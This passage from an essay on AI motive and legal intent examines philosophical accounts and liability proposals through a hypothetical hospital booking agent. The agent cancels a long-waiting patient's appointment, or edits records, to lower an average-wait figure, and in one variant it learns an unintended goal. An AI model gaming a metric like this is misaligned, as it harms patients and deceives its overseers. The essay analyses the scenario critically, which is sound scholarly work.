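Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who works on artificial intelligence, takes an engineering approach, asking what parts a mind would need, and how they would have to fit together, to do what human minds do. Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, quote his definition of "motivators", the parts of a mind that produce actions, change them or choose between them "in the light of beliefs". Motivators include motive generators, which produce new goals, and motive comparators, which compare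 goals.

Beaudoin and Sloman proposed to study these mechanisms by building a simulated robot nursemaid. It sits outside a nursery full of robot babies and sends instructions to simpler robots called nannies, most of which can carry only one baby at a time. The babies may fall into ditches, run out of battery or become ill, and they start hitting each other if too many crowd into one area. The nursemaid has to keep as many babies well as it can, but it can't attend to every signal.

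Suppose one baby's battery is low and another is heading for a ditch. Each fact can generate a goal. Beaudoin and Sloman give every goal an "insistence", a quick, rough measure of its importance and urgency, and a filter keeps less insistent goals from interrupting the nursemaid while it deals with something serious. The nursemaid can then assess the goals that pass the filter more carefully, considering how much time remains, what each rescue would require, and whether one trip could serve two purposes. If the baby by the ditch dies, the goal of saving it becomes pointless, and the nursemaid has to find and drop the plans that depended on that goal.

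According to Beaudoin and Sloman, people have many motivators that do not derive from any single top-level goal. Some goals matter to the agent only as means, and others matter in themselves. The booking agent has much less than this, since it is only instructed to minimise one average. It would come closer if it had a separate goal of protecting cancer patients' appointments and had to decide what to do when the two goals conflicted.

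Sloman's definition does not require a system to gain anything by reaching its goals. Something counts as a motivator because of its role in producing and selecting actions. According to the argument from ownership, the agent loses nothing if it fails, but on Sloman's account it could still have a motive. Rewards in training may explain how a system acquired a motivator without being what the system pursues, much as evolution explains why people like sweet food.

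*Elster's Eclecticism on Emotion* (2021) describes motivation in terms of reward instead. It holds that a mind must have some mechanism for comparing any behaviour with any other that might replace it, and that this comparison is based on expected reward. Beaudoin and Sloman deny that goals need a common scale. One goal may serve a person's concern for health and another their concern for friends, with no common unit for comparing the two. A committee member who refuses to tolerate unjustified discrimination can oppose a proposal on that ground without first assigning the refusal a numerical value.

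They also argue that if people scored all their goals on one scale, anyone who ranked A above B and B above C would have to rank A above C, and that people do not always rank goals this way. This is good evidence against a single stable scale but weaker evidence against reward, because a scale that shifted with mood or circumstances could produce the same inconsistency.

Emotion comes late in this account. In *Why robots will have emotions*, Sloman and Croucher (1981) proposed that the real or imagined fulfilment or violation of one motive can disturb the processes that other motives have started. Suppose the nursemaid is planning battery charging when a baby reaches the edge of a ditch. Comparing goals carefully would take too long, so the system needs a fast alarm that can interrupt the planning. A fast alarm has to be crude, so it will sometimes interrupt when it shouldn't. Oatley and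 Johnson-Laird (1987) classed this proposal with "conflict theories", which treat emotions as disturbances that accompany interruptions and discrepancies among a mind's goals.

This reverses the order in the argument from emotion, where an emotion has to move an agent before the agent has a motive. For Sloman and Croucher, motives must exist before an emotion can disturb them. A system with few goals and plenty of time might have motives and never become emotional.

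Sloman (2004), in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, complains that readers took the 1981 paper to show that intelligence requires emotion. The paper claimed instead that machinery which intelligence requires, at least in a robot with limited resources and a fast-changing environment, can also produce emotional states. Sloman finds the same mistake in the neurologist Antonio Damasio's argument from patients with frontal-lobe damage, who lose both emotional and intellectual abilities. Two abilities can depend on the same machinery without either depending on the other. Sloman accepts as a truism that action requires motivation, but he doesn't count every motive as an emotion. A general preference for saving effort, for example, is very different from fear of a stampeding herd. *Elster's Eclecticism on Emotion* makes the same distinction with the example of a professional investor, who may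 have a strong motive to close a million-dollar deal and feel nothing that we would call emotion.

Sloman treats some emotions as brief interruptions, but he treats jealousy and grief as long-term dispositions that may lie dormant until a reminder sets them off. Not every creature's architecture can support such states. A desire for revenge requires a lasting record of who did what, so a booking agent that kept no record from one day to the next could not hold a grudge against a patient. Critics who think spite requires feeling will reply that a lasting record and a tendency to interrupt other work do not amount to resentment. But they could accept everything Sloman says about motives and disagree with him only about emotions.

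### Motives as patterns in behaviour

Daniel Dennett's account does not require us to know how a system's parts are arranged. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predict that it will do what would best get it what it wants.

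Given the booking agent's purpose, it ought to want patients to see a doctor, so we would first predict that it offers the hundred-day patient the next free slot. When it cancels the appointment instead, we have to revise the desire we attributed to it. If we suppose that it wants a lower average, we can predict that it will cancel the appointment and look for another method if that fails. Dennett expects such revisions. We start by attributing sensible desires, and strange or harmful ones need a special explanation. Here the explanation would be how the hospital worded the target or how the developers trained the agent.

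Dennett thinks the intentional stance is more than the practical convenience that Freire and colleagues see in it. He argues that we can choose whether to adopt the stance, but that its success is a "perfectly objective" matter. On his view, a real believer is just something whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and in great detail.

Dennett defends this with a story about Martians who can calculate the movement of every particle on Earth. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors and predict each movement of his fingers and vocal cords. Dennett argues that they miss something real unless they also see that the broker wants to buy the shares. The broker, or somebody else, could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. Similarly, an engineer who traced every computation in the booking agent could predict the cancellation exactly,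 but might still not notice that the agent would have reached the same average by another route if the cancellation screen had been locked.

Dennett writes about belief and desire and offers no theory of motive. We can use Güver's account to extend his view and say that an agent's motive for an action is the outermost desire at work in the interpretation that best predicts what the agent does. Dennett accepts that two interpretations may predict equally well, and that there may then be no further fact about which is right. If "it wants a lower average" and "it wants to do what the hospital asked" predicted the agent's behaviour equally well in every situation, the agent might have no definite motive. Güver takes motives to be part of the agent's actual psychology and would probably be less willing to accept this.

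Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, cite Dennett in arguing that the law will need to give AI agents themselves incentives, in addition to holding their owners liable. Their example is an agent that plans a poetry reading. It chooses a venue, decides whom to invite and deals with clashing schedules, and no human makes those decisions. When one method fails, it tries another. Arbel and colleagues say they use words like "want" in "a purely behaviorist sense", and they do not claim that it feels like anything to an AI system to have a goal thwarted. They argue that a penalty can work if it gets in the way of the agent's goal and the agent can take this into account.

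That may be enough for incentives, but it is very broad. Arbel and colleagues use two examples to illustrate how living things respond to changing conditions: *E. coli* bacteria, which move towards nutrients and away from toxins, and the dodder, a parasitic vine that grows towards tomato plants in preference to wheat. They do not say that bacteria have motives, but an account of motive based on their use of "want" will need a further condition to exclude bacteria.

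### The thermostat objection

A thermostat set to 65 degrees Fahrenheit turns on the boiler when the room is colder than that. We could say it wants the room to be at 65 degrees and believes the boiler will warm it. If a goal that steers conduct is a motive, the thermostat seems to have a motive for turning on the boiler. Most people would find this absurd and might conclude that this view makes "motive" just another word for "mechanism".

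Dennett argues that we learn nothing new by taking the intentional stance towards the lectern in a lecture hall, a more extreme case than the thermostat. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, which correctly predicts that it won't move, but we knew that already and made up the beliefs to fit. This argument is less effective against the thermostat, because someone who knew nothing about its wiring could use "it wants 65 degrees" to make useful predictions.

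Dennett accepts the thermostat as the lowest kind of believer and describes what would make it a better example. Its inner states hardly concern heat, since the same device with different attachments could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. He imagines a thermostat that can see people shivering, be told how cold they are, and use enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is probably cold in December. It also chooses its own fuel and finds the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes it harder to use the device for anything except heating rooms, and more natural to say that it has beliefs about heat.

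A booking agent built on a language model could still pass this test even though the hospital could turn it into an invoicing agent by changing the prompt. Dennett's point is that a rich system responds to such a change. A thermostat connected to a water tank goes on opening and closing the same switch, but a language model given invoices instead of patient bookings could detect the difference and change what it did.

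Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks that Dennett should exclude the thermostat altogether. He proposes a "unity condition", under which we may explain behaviour by wants and beliefs only if they bring together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. He imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One stimulus produces one kind of movement, so saying that the creature wants food unifies nothing. Another animal might run, climb or swim for its food, depending on what it smells or hears. These movements have in common only that they tend to get it food, and seeing this lets us predict that it will go after a rabbit *somehow*.

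The hand-written scheduling program is like the thermostat in this respect. It cancels the patient whose removal leaves the lowest average, so saying that it wants a low average only restates the rule. Suppose instead that an agent can also edit records. It could cancel the hundred-day patient, which leaves an average of 25 days. It could reset that patient's starting date to today, which leaves 20. Or it could add five new patients who joined the list today, which also gives 20, because 200 days of waiting are now spread over ten people. These methods have little in common except their effect on the average. If the agent used whichever one was available, saying that it acted "to lower the average" would add information that a list of its commands did not contain.

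As an engineer might object, a single mechanism, the one that computes the next piece of text, produces all three actions. But it would also produce a recipe for soup, so it doesn't explain what the three actions share. Bennett makes a similar point about animals, whose physiology underlies everything they do, including their search for food.

Even if a motive requires a variety of means, it probably doesn't require planning. A child who snatches the last biscuit may have no plan, but the motive is still obvious. Planning lets an agent pursue goals further into the future, so it might keep a doctor's diary empty today to improve a figure next month. Sloman distinguishes systems that can represent and compare sequences of several steps from systems that simply act on the strongest of several competing impulses. He warns that behaviour may not reveal the difference, because training can give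 a system without planning many of the responses that a planner would work out for itself. This is awkward for anyone who, like Arbel and colleagues, wants to avoid looking inside the black box.

Competing goals also seem to make the question of motive worth asking. When a detective asks for a suspect's motive, several answers are possible, and the true one rules out the rest. For a system that only ever lowers averages, the answer is always the same, so we know it in advance. If the booking agent also had goals of protecting cancer patients and finishing before a deadline, we would learn something by finding out which goal had led it to skip a patient. A person with a single obsession still has a motive, though, so competing goals don't seem to be necessary for having one.

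### Mental causes and the question "why?"

Güver and Sloman both treat motives as causes of action, although Güver thinks that they also give an action its purpose. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, writes that a motive "is not a cause at all" and separates motives from what she calls mental causes. According to *Intention and Reasons for Action*, which quotes her definition, a mental cause is whatever brought on an action, thought or feeling, such as something the person saw or heard, or an idea that came to mind. If a woman shrieks because she sees a face at the window, the face is the mental cause of the shriek. She knows this without studying her own behaviour, but she didn't shriek in order to achieve anything. The same is true of someone who knocks a cup off a table because something startled them.

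An avenger who says "I killed him because he killed my brother" also points to an earlier event, but Anscombe counts this as a motive. It involves ideas of good and harm, since the avenger regards his brother's death as a harm and the killing as a harm in return. Other motives, such as friendship, put an action in a certain light without naming an earlier event or a further aim. Richter explains in *Intention in G.E.M. Anscombe (1919–2001)* that the answer to "why did you do that?" gives the significance the agent sees in the action. For Anscombe, an intention is an aspect of the action, not a prior event that causes it. Richter notes that this is contrary to the mainstream view.

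If she is right, an engineer who found the exact part of a network that led to the cancellation would have found its cause but not yet a motive. The distinction is useful even to people who think that motives are causes. If corrupted characters in a patient's record made the agent send a cancellation, the agent would not have sent it for the sake of anything. That would be a machine's equivalent of the shriek, unlike cancelling an appointment to lower the average.

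Anscombe also suggests a way to tell the two apart. People who do one thing to bring about another must treat "but if you do that, it won't happen" as an objection. So we could tell the agent, truthfully, that the hospital counts cancelled patients as still waiting, so the average will stay at 40. If the agent was cancelling the appointment to lower the average, it should stop or try something else, whereas if the corrupted characters caused the cancellation, the information would probably make no difference.

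The agent would not have to say anything to pass this test. Requiring a system to be able to say truthfully why it acted before it can have a motive would be too strict, although Anscombe defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "why?" applies. Anscombe also discusses intention in animals, which cannot answer the question at all. People lie about their motives or fail to recognise them, and the spiteful clerk who blames a computer error still acted from spite. Güver's account of unconscious motives requires only that a fully reflective version of the person would naturally give the desire as the reason.

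A convincing answer is not enough to establish a motive either. A language model has learned from an enormous number of explanations that people have given for their actions, and could produce a plausible one whatever had caused its behaviour. The answer would have to identify a goal that guided the behaviour, and another of Anscombe's examples shows how this differs from a record of what was done. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on both lists but the man buys margarine, his mistake is in what he bought, while the detective's is in what he wrote down.

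When people say what they are doing, their words usually guide the action, as the shopper's list does. The booking agent's words might do the same if it wrote "lower the average by cancelling the longest wait" and then followed that plan. If it acted first and then put together an explanation from its log, it would be in the detective's position, and its explanation would be only as good as the evidence. Arbel and colleagues cite research by Dillon Plunkett and others (2025), which found that language models can describe internal processes behind their decisions. That would give some models a better source than the log, although a report can be accurate without having guided the action.

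Even a sincere answer does not always settle the matter. Anscombe imagines a man who knowingly pumps poisoned water into a house and says that he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job. She asks whether people can determine what their intentions are just by saying so. She also thinks that the line between a mental cause and a reason is not always sharp, as in "I put it down because he told me to". The booking agent's most natural answer, "because the hospital asked me to", is of this kind. The instruction was a cause if it merely triggered the cancellation, as a shout might make someone drop a cup, but it was the agent's reason if the agent treated the hospital's wishes as counting in favour of cancelling. To understand that reason fully, we would also have to ask why the hospital wanted a lower average.

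## The view that the motive belongs to the people behind the system

On the third view, the motive behind the cancellation lies in people's reasons for wanting a lower average. The hospital may have wanted patients to see a doctor sooner, or a regulator may have been about to publish the figures, and the manager's bonus may have depended on them. The booking agent's objective is evidence of what the people who built it and set it to work wanted, but it is not itself a motive.

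The view is most convincing when someone uses the agent on purpose. Suppose the spiteful clerk tells the agent to remove the patient and to record a scheduling conflict as the reason. The motive is plainly the clerk's spite, whatever we think about the agent. In criminal law, someone who deliberately causes an "innocent agent", such as a child, to commit a crime is as guilty as if he had committed it himself. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that an AI system fits the role of innocent agent perfectly, because it can carry out a plan but cannot have a guilty mind.

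Usually, though, nobody has ordered the harmful act. The manager asked for shorter waits, and the agent chose the patient who was harmed. Even then, lawyers have a practical reason to focus on the people behind the agent. An AI system is property under current law, so a patient cannot sue it and the state cannot prosecute it. To hold anyone responsible, a court has to work out what the people involved wanted, knew and neglected.

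### Reading intent from a system's design

Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts treat what an AI system is built to pursue as a proxy for a person's intent, what it can predict as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for care. They call this a "permeable" legal fiction, because a court speaks as if the machine had intent and foresight only to look through it to the human choices behind it. Corporate personhood, by contrast, is an "opaque" fiction, because it puts a separate legal person between the victim and the people inside the company.

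They describe a system's goal as "the encoded, operational will of its human creators". They start from the fact that courts cannot observe intent and have always inferred it from other evidence. A company's written policy can show what the company intended even if no executive ever ordered the wrongful act. An objective function is like such a policy but more explicit, since it defines mathematically what the system should achieve. It is also preserved in technical records, so a claimant's lawyers can demand to see it before trial, along with the training reward and the examples that developers used to adjust the model.

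On this view, different objectives would support different degrees of blame. If developers rewarded a system for bypassing copyright protections, that would be direct evidence that they intended infringement. If they told it to "maximize user engagement at all costs" and it learned to serve addictive content, Mukherjee and Chang think the objective might show recklessness or negligence instead.

A formula is better evidence of its author's intention than of their motive, because it shows what they wanted the machine to maximise, but often not why. The scheduling program's formula left cancelled patients out of the average. A programmer who thought of the average as shorthand for "patients seen sooner" might have written it that way by oversight, and a manager who wanted flattering statistics might have asked for the same formula. To tell which happened, we would need other evidence, such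 as an email in which someone proposed counting cancelled patients and the manager refused.

The proxy for foresight rests on the idea that developers cannot call a result unforeseeable if their product predicted it. Mukherjee and Chang compare them to a drug company whose clinical data had revealed a side effect. If the booking agent's log contained the line "removing the longest wait lowers the average; patient remains unseen", anyone responsible for reading the log should have known. Mukherjee and Chang also argue that developers who train a model on text describing a risk cannot claim ignorance of it. This is less persuasive, because large language models are trained on text about almost every risk. Mukherjee and Chang leave it to the courts to decide how far the principle extends.

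Mukherjee and Chang judge care by a formula from Learned Hand, an American judge. A person is careless if *B* < *PL*, where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose that having a receptionist approve every cancellation would cost the hospital £2,000 a year, and that without this check there is a 5% chance each year of a cancellation that does £100,000 of harm. The expected loss is 0.05 × £100,000, or £5,000, so leaving out the check would be careless. In real cases *P* and *L* are often guesses, but they point out that an AI system's own risk assessments may provide these figures.

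Several people usually shape what a system does, so Mukherjee and Chang draw a graph with an arrow from each person or company to the system, and rate each arrow heavy, moderate or light. In their hypothetical example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system launches other agents that copy protected material. The developer's arrow is heavy if the developer rewarded fast data collection above legal compliance and ignored warnings in the logs. The user's arrow is light, unless the user told the system to bypass the restrictions on a competitor's website.

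### The RealPage case

Mukherjee and Chang apply the framework to five real disputes. One, which draws on all three proxies, concerns RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents to landlords. Price-fixing under the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, requires an agreement between competitors. If each landlord simply follows the same software, it isn't obvious that the landlords have agreed on anything.

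The US government sued RealPage in August 2024. It alleged that competing landlords gave the company confidential data, including the rents in signed leases and expected occupancy, and that RealPage's software combined this data to recommend a price for each flat. Landlords who adopted the recommendations allegedly charged more than competition would have allowed. A landlord who wanted to override a recommendation had to justify doing so, and disagreements went to RealPage's "pricing advisors". The government also accused RealPage of using its data to entrench its dominance of the market for such software.

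According to the government, the software's goal was to replace competition with coordination, and RealPage wanted landlords to "move in unison versus against each other". Mukherjee and Chang treat this as evidence of intent. On foresight, they point out that the software's predictions depended on information that competitors could not lawfully have shared directly, which suggests that RealPage knew what kind of arrangement it was running. On care, they note that the company allegedly built features to keep landlords compliant when it could have built ones to prevent collusion. They give heavy weight to the arrow from RealPage to its software and find the missing agreement in the landlords' decision to hand their pricing to a common system designed this way.

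In 2023 a federal court in Tennessee dismissed private claims about student housing but let those about ordinary rented flats proceed. During 2025 the Justice Department obtained proposed judgments that would stop two large landlords, Cortland and Greystar, from using software that relies on competitors' private data. That November, the Tennessee court gave preliminary approval to settlements in which 27 defendants would pay $141.8 million and stop sharing such data with RealPage. None of these steps established whether the allegations were true.

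RealPage is a favourable case for the framework because the software's alleged goal was what its makers were selling. The evidence for that goal also comes from the government's complaint and the company's reported statements rather than from a formula in the code, so a court could have drawn much the same conclusion about a spreadsheet from its sales brochure.

### Intent as a legal tool

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay ask what courts use intent for. In contract law, intent separates promises that courts will enforce from those they won't. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 American case, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to it because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a real offer. In criminal law, intent helps decide how much blame someone deserves. In the law of civil wrongs, people who know that their actions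 are substantially certain to cause harm count as intending it, even if they don't want it.

Gervais and Nay conclude that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility rather than a description of someone's state of mind. The useful question is whether a court would be justified in treating an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They therefore think Searle's distinction between original and derived intentionality matters little here, since the law has never required intent to be original.

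The farm case supports them well, because Zehmer would have lost even if he had proved he was joking. Their evidence from criminal law is weaker. They stress that juries infer intent from conduct, but intent can still be a fact about the defendant, just as an infection is a fact about the patient even when a doctor infers it from a fever. A defendant who proved he thought the gun was a toy would not be guilty of intending to kill. In criminal law, at least, intent seems to be a tool that depends on the defendant's actual state of mind.

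Gervais and Nay distinguish legal status from attribution, which debates about AI often conflate. Status concerns whether something is a legal person, which can own property, sue and claim rights. Attribution concerns whose act or intent the law takes some conduct to be. They cite *Anderson v. TikTok*, in which an American appeals court treated the recommendations of TikTok's algorithm as the company's own expressive conduct, without giving the algorithm any legal status.

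Gervais and Nay argue that treating a machine's conduct as intentional does not amount to treating the machine as a person. Attribution applies to one legal question at a time, so a system's conduct can count as intentional in a claim for damages but not in a criminal trial. People also remain responsible, and the machine acquires no rights. They compare the law on animals, which makes owners pay for the harm that dangerous animals do, without deciding what the animals had in mind. Unlike an animal's behaviour, an AI system's behaviour can be traced to objectives and design decisions that people chose.

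### The comparison with corporate intent

Corporations are the best precedent for attributing mental states to something without a mind. In 1909, in a case against a railway company, the US Supreme Court rejected the doctrine that corporations could not commit crimes. Since then, courts have mainly either treated an employee's state of mind as the company's or added together what several employees knew. An appeals court approved the second method in 1987, in a case against the Bank of New England, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their employees and should be held responsible for all of it.

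Suppose a hospital analyst knows that cancelled patients drop out of the average, a technician knows that the booking agent can cancel appointments, and a nurse knows that the hundred-day patient needs to be seen soon. None of them alone can see the danger. If a court combines what they know, the hospital knew that its agent had a reason and the means to cancel the appointment of someone who urgently needed it.

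Adding up knowledge in this way does not produce a motive, however. Nobody in the example wants the patient to lose the appointment. To find a purpose, a court would have to look at what the hospital rewarded or ordered, such as a policy of cutting the average whatever the consequences. Mukherjee and Chang rely on this part of corporate law when they compare an objective function to a company's policy. They also acknowledge that treating an employee's state of mind as the company's presupposes a culpable human somewhere in the organisation. If an AI system does the employee's work, that human may be missing.

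### Five factors for treating conduct as intentional

Gervais and Nay end by proposing five factors that courts should weigh. All of them bear on the booking agent:

- Autonomy and initiative. The hospital asked for a lower average, and the agent chose both the method and the patient. The wider the gap between the instruction and the result, the stronger the case for treating the conduct as more than a mechanical extension of the instruction.
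- Goal persistence. If the cancellation screen rejects the agent's request and the agent emails the patient instead, its conduct looks less like an accident. Gervais and Nay support this factor with an experiment of their own.
- Inducement of reliance. This factor would matter if the hospital had designed the agent to write to patients in a reassuring, authoritative voice and they trusted what it told them.
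- Opacity. If nobody can reconstruct why the agent picked this patient, a court might draw conclusions against whoever deployed it, so that ignorance does not become a defence.
- Deployment context. Healthcare is one of the high-risk fields in which Gervais and Nay would set a lower threshold.

Only autonomy and persistence make the agent's conduct look more purposeful. Its use in a hospital and the engineers' inability to explain it are reasons for making somebody answer for the harm, which is consistent with Gervais and Nay's claim that intent is a tool. But a court applying their test could therefore find the cancellation "intentional" without having learned why it happened.

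### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that current AI systems do not have intentions in the way that people do. If liability depended on intention, a company might escape it by having a machine do the work. They therefore want courts to apply objective standards, which measure conduct against what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the people involved were thinking.

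Ayres and Balkin would hold people liable for AI systems in three ways. People would be liable for what a system did on their behalf, much as employers are liable for their employees. They would also be liable for training or supervising it carelessly, and for offering it to others when a reasonable person would know that it might cause harm. Where the law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness to hold a human being liable, Ayres and Balkin would instead require those who design, maintain and use an AI system to act reasonably. Using a machine should not lower the standard where the law already demands more than reasonable care, as it does of people who manage other people's money.

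This would make it easier to win a case. Ayres and Balkin argue that the more demanding test of a guilty mind applies to people because it protects liberty. An American politician who sues for libel must prove "actual malice", which here means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Without that rule, people might be too frightened to say true and useful things about politicians. A language model has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence, so Ayres and Balkin think a model that makes up a crime and attributes it to someone should be compared to a defective product rather than a reckless journalist.

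The company that makes a language model can fear lawsuits, even though the model can't. A developer who faced a lawsuit for every careless sentence about a politician might have the model refuse to discuss politicians at all. Ayres and Balkin accept that the rules should not chill useful innovation. They also consider readers' right to receive information, but answer that courts do not excuse a malicious libel just because people wanted to hear it. That is true, but it doesn't show how much accurate information readers would lose under a negligence rule.

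Ayres and Balkin still give human intentions some role. In their view, someone who writes a prompt to get defamatory material about a public figure, whether or not it is true, would count as acting with actual malice. In a shorter version of the argument for the University of Oxford's law blog, they call the people who design, deploy and use AI "the real parties in interest".

Gervais and Nay cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of the view that machines cannot have intentions and that everything traces back to a human being, but the two pairs disagree less than this suggests. Where the law requires an intention, Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. They would apply this presumption to any program, however simple, whereas Gervais and Nay would first ask how autonomous and persistent the program was.

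### The waiting list under the three proposals

Suppose the hundred-day patient becomes seriously ill after the cancellation and sues. A software company trained the booking agent, and the hospital manager wrote its instruction. The company had scored the agent on practice lists using only the average wait. In one test the agent had emptied most of a list, and a log recorded this. The hospital let the agent cancel appointments without anyone's approval.

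Under Operational Agency, the patient's lawyers would ask for the instruction, the training reward and the log. The company chose a reward the system could earn by removing patients, ignored a warning from its own test and built no safeguard, so its arrow would be heavy. The manager's arrow would be lighter because "cut the average waiting time" is an ordinary request. It would be much heavier if the company had shown the manager the log and the manager had replied, "Fine, the figures are due on Friday." Unlike the technical records, that reply would also show a motive.

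Under *The Phantom Agent*, a court deciding the patient's claim could treat the cancellation as the hospital's own deliberate act. The hospital chose to give the agent discretion and took the risk of how the agent would use it, so it could not object that the agent had gone too far. Nobody would be guilty of a crime on this basis, because Gervais and Nay would still require a human with a guilty mind.

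A court that followed Ayres and Balkin would ask how a reasonable hospital would run a waiting list and how a reasonable company would test such a product. The hospital would have been responsible for a human clerk who cancelled the appointment to improve the figures, and it should not be better off for having replaced the clerk with software.

The patient might therefore win under any of the proposals, but each would give a different answer to "Why did you do this to me?" Mukherjee and Chang's method might show that someone wanted the figures to look good and accepted the harm. Under Gervais and Nay's proposal, the answer could be that the hospital did it on purpose, even if nobody who worked there knew. Under Ayres and Balkin's, it would be that the hospital or the company had been careless, which is not a motive.

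### When nobody wanted the goal

Suppose instead that everyone behaved well. The company rewarded the agent for the number of patients who saw a doctor each week, and the hospital asked it to get people seen sooner. But short practice lists tended to go with high scores, and the agent came to pursue short lists. Nobody wrote that goal, asked for it or would have approved of it. The people behind the agent had good motives for building and using it, but no motive for cancelling this appointment.

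This is a serious objection to the third view. An encoded objective can be evidence of what people wanted because people encoded it. If the agent pursues a different goal, treating that goal as its makers' will would credit them with a wish they never had. In 2004 Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for a related problem. As Mukherjee and Chang summarise the argument, a machine that keeps learning may behave in ways its manufacturer and operator could not have predicted even in principle, and then the usual grounds for holding them responsible no longer apply.

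A system can produce results nobody wanted even if it hasn't learned a strange goal. In another of Mukherjee and Chang's case studies, job applicants allege that screening software made by Workday discriminated by race, age and disability. Mukherjee and Chang describe the software's objective as ranking candidates by their similarity to people who had succeeded before. If past employers were biased, that objective can reproduce the bias without anyone wanting it to.

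Mukherjee and Chang concede part of the objection. There is no fault under their framework if harm results from behaviour that a reasonable developer could not have predicted and weak safeguards did not contribute to it. They think this properly protects careful developers. To keep the exception narrow, they do not count a risk as unforeseeable if the system itself had flagged it. They also expect difficulty with platforms where AI agents learn strategies from thousands of other agents, because the resulting harm may not be traceable to any one person's choices.

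### Negligence, recklessness and risk creation

The usual reply is that people can be responsible for harm they never wanted. The law has several standards for this, ranked by how guilty a mind each requires.

| Standard | What a court must find | Example from the hospital | What the person is to blame for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Someone aimed at the result | The clerk tells the agent to remove the patient | The cancellation itself |
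| Recklessness | Someone consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk | The manager sees the agent cancel patients in a test and launches it anyway | Running the risk |
| Negligence | Someone took less care than a reasonable person would | Nobody checks what the agent does with a long list | Carelessness |
| Strict liability | The person's product or activity caused the harm | The hospital pays, however careful it was | Nothing |

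Negligence closes much of the gap because it doesn't depend on what anyone wanted. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw the victim into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi's software mistook the accident for a side collision and pulled over to get out of traffic, dragging the victim about 20 feet. Nobody at Cruise wanted that, and pulling over was meant as a safety measure. Mukherjee and Chang analyse the case using their proxies for foresight and care, leaving out the one for intent. They argue that Cruise should have foreseen that someone might be under the car, and that its rival Waymo had published a safer procedure, which was to stop. This is a good argument, but an ordinary one about a defective product, and it doesn't use the software's objective as evidence of human intent because there was no such intent to find.

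Recklessness carries more blame, and Gervais and Nay would apply it to the decision to deploy a system, since a person made that choice. They add that as evidence accumulates about how persistently AI agents pursue their goals, people who deploy them in hospitals or banks will find it harder to claim that they didn't know. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, people who suspect a danger and deliberately avoid testing for it may count as knowing about it.

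The manager may know that AI agents sometimes behave unexpectedly without knowing that this agent is likely to cancel appointments. Recklessness requires actual awareness of a substantial risk, and the manager may never have read a research paper about AI. If courts inferred awareness too readily from expert publications, they would be punishing negligence as recklessness. A test log on the manager's desk would be much better evidence of awareness.

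Recklessness also partly answers the objection to the third view. There may be no human motive for the cancellation, but there is usually one for running the risk. The manager who launched the agent after seeing the test might have done it for the bonus, to please a superior, or because ten other patients would be seen sooner. These motives matter because a risk taken for the sake of patients is easier to justify than one taken for a bonus.

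Legislators could go further and punish people for creating the risk. American criminal law already has reckless endangerment offences that do not require anyone to be hurt. Gervais and Nay suggest similar offences for deploying badly controlled AI systems in high-risk settings, so that prosecutors would not have to connect a particular injury to a particular intention. They warn that broad offences would deter useful work, and want criminal law to remain a last resort. For most harm they prefer civil claims and regulation, with compulsory insurance or compensation funds where proving fault would be unrealistic.

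All of these replies make someone responsible, but they assign less blame. A negligent hospital owes the patient money, but it has not wronged the patient as the spiteful clerk would have. Under strict liability the hospital pays even if it did nothing wrong, so the payment cannot count as condemnation. That may be acceptable to a patient who needs money for treatment, but less so to one who wants somebody to admit wrongdoing.

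Blame can also fall on the wrong person. After a self-driving Uber test car killed someone in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators found that the driver had been distracted and failed to watch the road. But Mukherjee and Chang use the case to show how the nearest person can be held liable, however little control that person had over the system. The receptionist on duty when the booking agent cancelled the appointment could be blamed in the same way.

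Even strict liability requires someone to pay. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper in which Shruti Rajagopalan argues that the comparison with corporations fails on this point. For two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to Hindu idols and rivers, have acted through human officeholders whom the law can "locate, question, prosecute, and replace". An AI agent sometimes has no identifiable human in that position. The hospital's agent does, because the hospital and its manager are still there. If an unknown person had released the agent onto the internet and abandoned it, that person might have had an ordinary human motive, but nobody would be able to find out what it was.

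## Whether current models have anything like emotion or motivation

So far the booking agent has had no emotions, because nobody put any into the example. Real AI agents are harder to describe. The language models they run on often write that they are excited about a project or sorry about a mistake, and researchers have started testing whether anything inside the models corresponds to such words. Their results could support four different claims:

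- The model describes emotion or motivation, for example by writing that it is eager to help.
- The model represents an emotion, which means that some pattern of activity inside it stands for, say, fear.
- The representation influences what the model does.
- The model feels the emotion.

A novelist can describe a husband's jealousy, have an idea of jealousy in mind, and use that idea to decide what the husband does next, all without being jealous. Evidence that a model describes an emotion, represents it, or is influenced by that representation is therefore not by itself evidence that the model feels it.

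### Models' ratings of their own motivation

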